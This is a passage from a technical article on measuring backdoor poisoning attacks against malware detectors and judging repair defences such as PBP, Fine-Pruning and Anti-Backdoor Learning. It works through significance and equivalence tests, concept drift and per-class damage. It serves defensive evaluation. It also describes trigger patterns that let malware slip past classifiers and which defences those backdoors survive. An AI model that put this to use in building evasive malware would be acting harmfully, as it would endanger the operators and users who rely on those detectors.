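Both margins may be too small. Joyce and colleagues list only 120,000 64-bit Windows test files in total, half as many as Utomo and colleagues report. With 60,000 malicious files, the sampling margin would be ±0.36 points. The published standard deviations also seem to come from dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less, which is usual for small samples. Correcting for that would widen the margin between runs to about ±53 points.

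The finding that carriers matter holds despite this uncertainty, because the Combined trigger's success rate was 65 points higher with malware-like carriers than with random ones, which is more than even the wider margin. But there isn't enough data to tell whether Combined values (72.3%) work better than typical benign values (67.2%), because the gap is only five points and both rates varied a lot.

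More runs would quickly narrow the margin. With the same standard deviation, it would be about ±22 points with five runs, ±12.5 with ten and ±6.5 with thirty. Fewer runs are enough for some attacks. The rare-value trigger's 99.14% has a margin of only ±0.15 points after three runs.

Utomo and colleagues don't state what changed between runs. Boosted trees have no random starting weights, so the variation probably came from the choice of training files or carriers, unless they also set LightGBM to sample files or features at random. They could test each source separately by changing only the carriers in one set of runs and only the training files in another.

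To get an interval for the trigger-specific effect, a tester should train a clean and a poisoned model in each run, using the same ordinary files and the same seed. Each pair gives four miss rates, from which the tester calculates one effect, and the spread of those effects across runs gives the interval. Pairing the models also removes variation that affects both equally.

### Comparing two models on the same files

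When two models judge the same files, the files on which they agree can't show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. Suppose that a clean model misses 400 of 10,000 plain malware files and a poisoned model misses 440:

| | Poisoned model catches | Poisoned model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model catches | 9,540 | 60 |
| Clean model misses | 20 | 380 |

If the models were equally good, the 80 disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic, in the version that Dietterich gives, is

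(|60 − 20| − 1)² / (60 + 20) = 19.0

Equally good models would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so this difference is very unlikely to come from the choice of test files. A test that treated the two results as separate samples would not detect the difference, because miss rates of 4.0% and 4.4% on 10,000 files each could easily differ by chance (p = 0.16). When the models disagree on only a few files, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each disagreement as a coin toss. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, uses the exact test.

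McNemar's test compares two finished models, and Dietterich warns that it doesn't measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in training. When two clean models are trained with different seeds, one might also be right in 60 of their 80 disagreements, so the tester should run the same test on pairs of clean models.

Tests across runs have the opposite weakness, because they can't reach significance with too few runs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that with three pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. The smallest possible two-sided p-value for n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

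### Why "no significant loss" doesn't mean no loss

Attack papers often aim to show that a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact. A non-significant difference doesn't prove this, because small tests often fail to detect real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which two models disagree on 10% of items, with one right on 6% and the other on 4%. McNemar's test would detect this two-point difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 test items, and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

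An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual method. The tester chooses a margin below which a difference is negligible, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two models. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the models are equivalent for practical purposes. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

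For a poisoned detector, the quantity of interest is the rise in the miss rate on plain malware. If b files are missed only by the clean model and c only by the poisoned one, out of n, the 90% interval is approximately

(c − b)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The table applies it to the example above and to a much smaller test with the same 0.4-point rise. The chosen margin is 1 point.

| Malware files | Missed only by clean model | Missed only by poisoned model | 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
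|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 to 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 1 | 3 | −0.26 to 1.06 | No | Not shown |

The damage in the large test is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. In the small test, the damage isn't significant, but we can't rule out a rise of more than 1 point. The formula is rough with only four disagreements, though an exact calculation wouldn't make this test informative. If a paper reported only significance, the poison in the small test would look less harmful than the poison in the large one.

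The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, even the large test wouldn't establish equivalence, because its interval extends to 0.55. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers state the margin and justify it by its practical consequences. For a vendor facing 560,000 new malware samples a day, a margin of 0.5 points would allow up to 2,800 extra misses daily.

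Like McNemar's test, this calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of test files. To claim that an attack doesn't harm ordinary detection in general, the tester also needs a confidence interval across training runs. If three pairs of runs have an average difference of zero, the standard deviation of the differences must be below about 0.3 points to establish equivalence within 0.5 points. With ten pairs, it can be almost 0.9 points.

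Utomo and colleagues don't report the clean model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how much the poisoning lowered it. Even if that baseline were known exactly, three runs would leave some uncertainty about the loss. On EMBER2024, the condition with the lowest clean accuracy (98.52%) has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, so its 90% interval is about ±0.3 points. If the change in accuracy came entirely from missed malware, the interval for the miss rate would be about ±0.6 points.

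### New malware without any poison

Malware authors can make a detector miss more files without access to its training data. According to *Trident* (2026), they often upload early versions of their programs to VirusTotal and keep changing the code until nothing flags it. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues' detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.954 on these files, compared with 0.997 on ordinary test files.

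In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how time affects malware classifiers, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. When they mixed all the years in training and testing, a neural network using Drebin's features had an F1 of 0.84. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones, its F1 fell to 0.36. The F1 of Drebin's linear classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since the mixed training data included apps from all five years, but the age of the training data is probably the main reason.

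More recently, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of model on 20 combinations of malware families. Here too, regularly retrained models were much more accurate than models that were never retrained. Retraining only when a drift test raised an alarm was nearly as good.

Kan and colleagues propose that every training file should be older than every test file, that benign and malicious test files should come from the same period, and that the test set should contain a realistic share of malware. The second rule matters because a model may otherwise learn to recognise a file's age. If all the malware is older than the benign software, for example, the model can treat the use of a new Android function as a sign that an app is benign, even though the function is unrelated to safety.

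A time-ordered split makes the miss rates realistic, but it doesn't separate poisoning from drift. Suppose a poisoned model misses 4% of plain malware when the vendor installs it in March and 9% of new malware in June. If a clean model trained on unpoisoned files from the same dates also misses 9% in June, drift explains the whole five-point rise. Without the clean model, that rise could be mistaken for damage from poisoning. The two models must be trained on files from the same dates and tested on the same June files.

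Drift is less likely to look like a backdoor in a laboratory test, where the plain and triggered files are two versions of the same programs. In a real attack, however, the triggered malware may all be recent, while the plain malware comes from an older collection. The detector might then miss more of the triggered files because they are newer. Investigators can check by adding the suspected trigger to the older malware or, if possible, removing it from the new files. If they can't do either, they should at least compare files from the same weeks.

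### What the Toronto study adds

Some operators use a drift detector alongside the malware classifier to find files that differ from the training data. Analysts then inspect the most unusual ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked the classifier and detector together, using Windows files from the Bodmas dataset and Android apps from the AndroZoo collection.

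They also make one of the comparisons that most attack papers leave out. They added the same pattern to malware and tested it on two versions of a classifier, one trained without poison and one whose training data included benign files with that pattern. The classifier was a small neural network, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The attacker knew only a tenth of the training data and designed the pattern on a substitute model, either an ordinary network or an autoencoder, which compresses a file's features into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the features from them. The limit caps how much the pattern may change.

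| Files and limit | Pattern designed on | Missed without poison | Missed with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, limit 0.25 | Ordinary network | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, limit 1 | Ordinary network | 100% | 100% |
| Windows, limit 0.25 | Small autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Windows, limit 1 | Small autoencoder | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Android, 50 features | Ordinary network | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | Ordinary network | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

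The poisoned models were trained with 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android apps. Most of the misses also occurred in models trained without those samples, so the trigger patterns mainly evade detection without needing a backdoor. Changes in software over time can't explain the high miss rates, because the test malware came from the classifier's own training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot found similar results on later malware.

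Chance probably doesn't explain the differences at the lower limits. Without poison, the standard deviation for the 77.7% result was 3.2 points, which gives a margin of about ±1.2 points over 30 runs. The paper doesn't report the spread for the poisoned models in this comparison, but if it was similar, the rise to 85.5% and the fall from 78.5% to 73.7% are both much larger than chance would likely produce.

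Tian and colleagues also found that poisoning weakened some triggers, perhaps because the attacker had fitted them to the clean network. Here the attacker never saw the clean network, so the cause must be different. The experiment lacks a control model trained with 1,000 extra ordinary benign files, which would show whether the pattern in the poisoned files caused the result.

A tester who compares only poisoned classifiers could also mistake a rising miss rate for a backdoor that gets stronger with more poison. With the small autoencoder's pattern and a limit of 1, the miss rate on Windows malware rose steadily from 87.1% with 100 poisoned files to 91.3% with 1,000. The classifier without poison missed 95.6%, so every attack in this series did worse than no poisoning.

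When Yang, Lie and Papernot included the drift detector, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier called the malware benign and the file was not among the 500 that analysts would inspect. This success rate sometimes fell as they added poison, even when the classifier alone missed nearly all the triggered malware. They think the autoencoder inside the drift detector could not fit all the triggered files near the centre of the benign files, so it moved them further away, where they looked more unusual. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance hardly changed, so the explanation may apply only to some designs.

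A fall in overall success doesn't show that the classifier's backdoor has weakened, so studies should report the classifier's misses separately. The experiments assume that every file added in the update came from the attacker. In practice, ordinary new software would take some of those places, and researchers would need a clean update to measure its effect on the miss rates.

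## How should results be read after a defence has been applied?

Some defences are meant to repair a detector after poisoning, usually by removing parts of the network or training it further. Researchers judge these repairs mainly by how far the attack success rate falls. But the attack success rate is zero for a detector that labels every file malicious, and 100% for one that labels every file benign, even if nobody poisoned it. A lower rate is evidence of repair only if the detector still classifies files without the trigger accurately.

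Most studies therefore report clean accuracy as well, and some combine the two numbers. *PBP* uses a defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and one that removes a perfect backdoor without lowering clean accuracy gets 1. Suppose a backdoored detector has an attack success rate of 99% and a clean accuracy of 99%, and a defence makes it flag every file. The attack success rate falls to 0, and accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 50%. The rating is (0.99 − 0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.75, halfway between no change and a perfect repair, even though the detector is now useless.

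### Anti-Backdoor Learning on two malware detectors

Xin and colleagues tried several defences against RAMP, with 320 poisoned files making up 1% of the training data. Two of them changed the network:

| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Fine-Pruning | 98.86% → 98.48% | 95.4% → 88.6% |
| MalConv | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 98.86% → 55.95% | 95.4% → 99.85% |
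| MalConvGCG | Fine-Pruning | 99.01% → 99.02% | 21.9% → 14.9% |
| MalConvGCG | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 99.00% → 50.00% | 21.9% → 0% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on networks learning poisoned files unusually quickly. It sets aside the training files with the lowest error, makes the network unlearn them, and fine-tunes it on the rest. Here it set aside 1% of the training files, or about 320. None of these were poisoned for MalConv and eight were for MalConvGCG, while a random choice would have included about three poisoned files. Both networks therefore unlearned almost entirely ordinary files.

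The attack success rate of zero on MalConvGCG probably reflects a detector that flags every file as malware rather than a complete repair. Such a detector would catch all the triggered malware and score 50% accuracy on a balanced test, which is the accuracy reported. Xin and colleagues don't publish the false-positive rate, so this is an inference, but the two figures are hard to explain otherwise. For a detector to catch all the triggered malware and still miss much of the plain malware, the trigger would have to make files look more malicious.

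The MalConv result is harder to interpret. With equal numbers of benign and malicious files, the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to twice the overall error, which is 2 × 44.05 = 88.1%. The miss rate on plain malware could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 88%:

| Benign files flagged | Plain malware missed | Triggered malware missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 0% | 99.85% | 99.85 points |
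| 44.05% | 44.05% | 99.85% | 55.8 points |
| 0% | 88.1% | 99.85% | 11.75 points |

The published figures fit both the top row, where the backdoor is intact in a detector that flags most harmless software, and the bottom row, where the detector calls nearly everything benign and the trigger makes little difference. Xin and colleagues are right that the defence failed, but these figures don't show how much of the 99.85% is still due to a backdoor. The false-positive rate alone would largely answer that question.

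The two networks may have failed in opposite directions because they unlearned different kinds of files. Unlearning benign files should push a network towards flagging everything, and unlearning malware should push it towards flagging nothing. Xin and colleagues don't report the labels of the files the defence set aside, so this is only a guess.

The result is much clearer for Fine-Pruning, which the backdoor survived. This defence removed the 30% of channels in MalConv's convolutional layer that responded least to clean files, then fine-tuned the network on clean data for five epochs (passes through the data). MalConv was still 98.48% accurate afterwards, so it missed at most about 3% of plain malware. It missed 88.6% of triggered malware, a gap of at least 85 points.

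The attack's success rate fell by about seven percentage points on both networks, but that is 7% of the original successes on MalConv and 32% on MalConvGCG. It is unclear whether pruning caused the fall, because fine-tuning alone might have had the same effect. Testing a network fine-tuned without pruning would show whether it does.

The other defence, STRIP, tries to recognise triggered files as they arrive, without changing the network. It adds harmless content to a file in different ways and treats the file as suspicious if the network's verdict hardly changes. With STRIP set to reject 5% of clean files, all the triggered files got through, whereas rejecting 5% of files at random would have stopped about 5% of them.

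### PBP, a repair method for malware classifiers

*PBP* (December 2024) describes what its researchers call the first method for removing backdoors from malware classifiers after training. The defender has the trained network and a small set of clean files, but doesn't know the trigger or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The method depends on batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales the numbers passing through a network and keeps a record of their average and spread. In a poisoned network, these records also reflect the poisoned files. The defender trains a new network to classify the clean files correctly and to match the poisoned network's records. The method then marks the weights that this training pushes hardest, by default the top 5% in each layer, as possibly supporting the backdoor.

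The defender then returns to the poisoned network, adds random noise to its weights and fine-tunes it on the clean files. Every other training step reverses the updates to the marked weights, so that the network unlearns whatever they contribute. The ordinary steps in between are meant to preserve its accuracy.

The researchers tested PBP on their rebuilt versions of the Combined attack on EMBER and the selective Kuguo attack on Android apps. The networks had three hidden layers, and the clean set was 10% the size of the training data.

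| Data | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.01% → 96.57% | 99.2% → 17.8% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.94% → 96.52% | 98.8% → 15.4% |
| EMBER | 2% | 98.98% → 96.57% | 99.4% → 17.8% |
| EMBER | 5% | 98.99% → 96.41% | 99.4% → 17.6% |
| Android | 0.5% | 98.53% → 96.76% | 82.9% → 3.8% |
| Android | 1% | 98.56% → 96.88% | 99.9% → 13.3% |
| Android | 2% | 98.58% → 96.64% | 99.5% → 4.7% |
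| Android | 5% | 98.59% → 96.86% | 99.7% → 0.9% |

(The EMBER results after repair are identical at 0.5% and 2% poison, so one of them may be a copying error.)

On EMBER, PBP did far better than the competing fine-tuning methods, all of which left the attack success rate above 99%. Only some of the Android results show a rate of nearly 0%, although a 2025 talk on *PBP* uses that figure to summarise the results.

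The Android results are good evidence of repair. A clean network missed only 0.01% of the triggered Kuguo apps, so poisoning caused almost all the misses, and PBP removed most of them. The lower accuracy after repair could mean that the network was just flagging more apps, but further training makes this less likely. After the researchers trained the repaired networks for another 20 epochs, accuracy rose to between 97.5% and 98.2%, while the attack success rate stayed between 0.03% and 8.3%. At 0.5% poison, the network got back to within 0.4 points of its original accuracy and missed only 5.7% of triggered malware, whereas a much stricter detector would have lost more accuracy.

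The EMBER results are more puzzling, because the repaired networks missed much less triggered malware than a clean one. The paper's table gives the clean network a miss rate of 70.2% on triggered malware, although its text says up to 90%. If the table is right, a repair that exactly reversed the poisoning would have left the miss rate at about 70%. At 0.5% poison, PBP cut the miss rate by 81 points, and reversing the poisoning can account for at most 29 of them. The rest must come from a change that would also help against a trigger that evades detection without any poisoning.

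Part of that change may be more false alarms. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to benign files that the repaired network labels malicious. They don't give the false-positive rate, but we can estimate it. Half the EMBER test files are benign, so an accuracy of 96.57% means that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 6.9%. If the network still missed about 1% of plain malware, as it did before the repair, it flagged nearly 6% of benign files, up from about 1%.

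A stricter threshold probably can't explain the whole improvement. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier threshold example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 6% would lower the poisoned network's miss rate on triggered malware only from 99% to about 95%, so PBP must also have changed how the network scores the trigger. But under the same assumption, resetting the repaired network to 1% false positives would raise its miss rate on triggered malware from 18% to about 43%. Real scores may be distributed quite differently, so the researchers would need to measure the miss rate at that setting.

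### How much clean data a repair needs

The paper claims that PBP needs clean data equal to only 1% of the training set, but this also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. With that little clean data on Android, at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate fell from 82.9% to 2.9%, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 91.3%. If all the additional errors were false alarms, the network flagged between 8% and 9% of benign apps, which few operators would accept.

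The contents of the clean set mattered too. When the Android set included malware from only three families, the attack's success rate after repair was 100%, compared with 0.6% when it included 30. On EMBER, a clean set with one malicious file for every ten benign ones left the network with an accuracy of 83.2% and a success rate of 35.0%. At that accuracy, the network might have missed up to 33.6% of plain malware, so general damage could explain almost all of the success rate. The network could instead have flagged a third of all benign files, with the success rate coming from a surviving backdoor.

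Nobody seems to have published an independent test of PBP since. Xin and colleagues didn't include it among their defences in 2026. PBP works only on networks with batch-normalisation layers, so it can't repair a boosted-tree detector such as LightGBM.

### Running the same defence on a clean model

Applying PBP to the clean EMBER network would help explain PBP's results. If the share of triggered malware that the network missed also fell from 70% to around 18%, PBP would be making networks more resistant to this trigger whether or not they contained a backdoor. The paper's tables don't include this test.

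In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran this kind of control on image classifiers. They trained a "twin" of each poisoned network with the same settings and random seed but without the poison, then applied the same defence to both. Their software doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images among their 50,000. They accepted a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%. The table shows how much accuracy the networks lost on average under some of the defences, in percentage points, over 11 pairs of networks.

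| Defence | Cost to the poisoned network | Cost to the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.4 | 33.2 |

SAU and I-BAU both try to make a network unlearn changes that could act as triggers. Accuracy fell more in the twins than in the poisoned networks, so removing a backdoor can't fully explain the loss. The poisoned networks had started about two points lower and perhaps had less accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues warn that, because of this gap, the difference between the two drops doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by removing the backdoor.

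Anti-Backdoor Learning destroyed 41 of 50 twins across the attacks tested, which makes the collapse of Xin and colleagues' malware detectors less surprising. The defence sets aside a fixed share of files, so if hardly any of them are poisoned, the network unlearns mostly ordinary files, much as it would on clean data. Running the defence on a clean MalConv would show whether the poison contributed to the collapse.

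A defence can also seem to improve a network for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In three of the 16 attacks in the image software, a configuration setting kept the learning rate from falling during training, which left the networks under-trained, and fine-tuning then completed their training. For one of these attacks, three fine-tuning defences raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only that setting, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

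Something similar could easily happen with malware detectors, which are often out of date. An ordinary update, for example, made D'Onghia and colleagues' old AvastNet miss plain malware far less often. If a defender repaired such a network using recent files, the benefit of the newer data could hide a lot of damage caused by the repair.

The accuracy lost to a defence also depends on how much clean data it uses. On image networks without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. On the Android data, PBP lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with a 1% clean set and by 1.8 points with a 10% set. Readers therefore can't directly compare accuracy losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data.

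### Damage confined to a few classes

Unchanged overall accuracy doesn't show that a repair was harmless. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of image classifiers on each class before and after repair, using three datasets, three main attacks and six repair methods. For each method, the researchers chose the most accurate version of the network with an attack success rate of 10% or less before looking at individual classes. The table shows some of the results, averaged over successful repairs.

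| Images | Attack and repair | Success rate after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of objects | Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 points | 25.0 points |
| 100 classes of objects | BadNet, ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 points | 52.0 points |
| 43 classes of traffic signs | Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 points | 25.2 points |

With 100 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, and gains in other classes can outweigh that. Song and colleagues also report the average loss among the worst-hit 20% of classes, because the largest single loss doesn't show how many other classes lost accuracy. For the D3 repair in the table, that average was 11 points.

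Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. The 100-class test set has 100 images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 15 of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The standard deviation of the change is then √15, or about 4 points, and the largest loss among 100 classes would be around 10 points even if the repair did no systematic harm. Several of the reported worst-class losses are about that size, but losses of 25 or 52 points are much too large to explain this way.

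The damage was also hard to predict. In the ANP example it fell on the class that the attacker wanted the network to choose, but in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, that class was never the worst hit. Different repair methods usually harmed different classes of the same network.

No one has tested whether repairs damage malware families in this way. Song and colleagues studied only images and left smaller subgroups and other tasks to future work. A malware detector also differs from their networks because it labels files only as malicious or benign, not by family. If a repair makes a detector stricter, the detector might catch more malware from every family but wrongly flag particular kinds of benign software, such as installers.

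In PBP, the Android training data included 323 malware families, and the repair removed the Kuguo backdoor even when the clean set had malware from only about 30 of them. PBP doesn't report whether the repaired network still recognised the other 290 or so. The network seems most likely to have lost accuracy on those families, because the fine-tuning included no examples of them.

A tester should compare the repaired model's miss rate for each malware family with the rates of both the poisoned model before repair and a clean model. The comparison with the poisoned model shows what the repair changed. But if poisoning had already made the detector miss a family, that comparison would show no loss, and the tester would find the problem only by comparing with the clean model.

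### What to report after a defence

A full report gives the four miss rates both before and after the defence, and the false-positive rate of every model. This requires applying the defence to the clean model as well as the poisoned one. The table below uses invented figures to show what the additional measurements add. For brevity, it gives the false-positive rate only for the poisoned model.

| | Clean, plain | Clean, triggered | Poisoned, plain | Poisoned, triggered | False positives |
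|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 5% | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Defence A | 5% | 6% | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Defence B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 40% |
| Defence C | 45% | 46% | 45% | 47% | 1% |

Defences A and B both reduce the attack success rate from 95% to 7%. Defence A is a real repair and leaves a trigger-specific effect of only one point. Defence B makes the detector flag 40% of benign files. If the operator reset the threshold to 1% false positives, much of the triggered malware might get through again. The tester should therefore also report the miss rates after the threshold is reset.

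Defence C removed the backdoor as thoroughly as Defence A, even though the success rate is still 47%, since the trigger-specific effect is again only one point. But it also made the detector miss nearly half of all malware. The clean model misses just as much after the same defence, so the defence must have caused that damage.

A low success rate may also not last. Song and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Min and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, in which image networks that seemed repaired quickly recovered their backdoors or still contained dormant ones that an attacker could reactivate. Training the Android networks for 20 more epochs didn't restore the Kuguo backdoor, but that training used only clean files. A harder test would give the repaired network and a clean one the same few poisoned files in a later update. If the repaired network starts missing triggered malware much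 sooner than the clean one, some of the backdoor probably survived.
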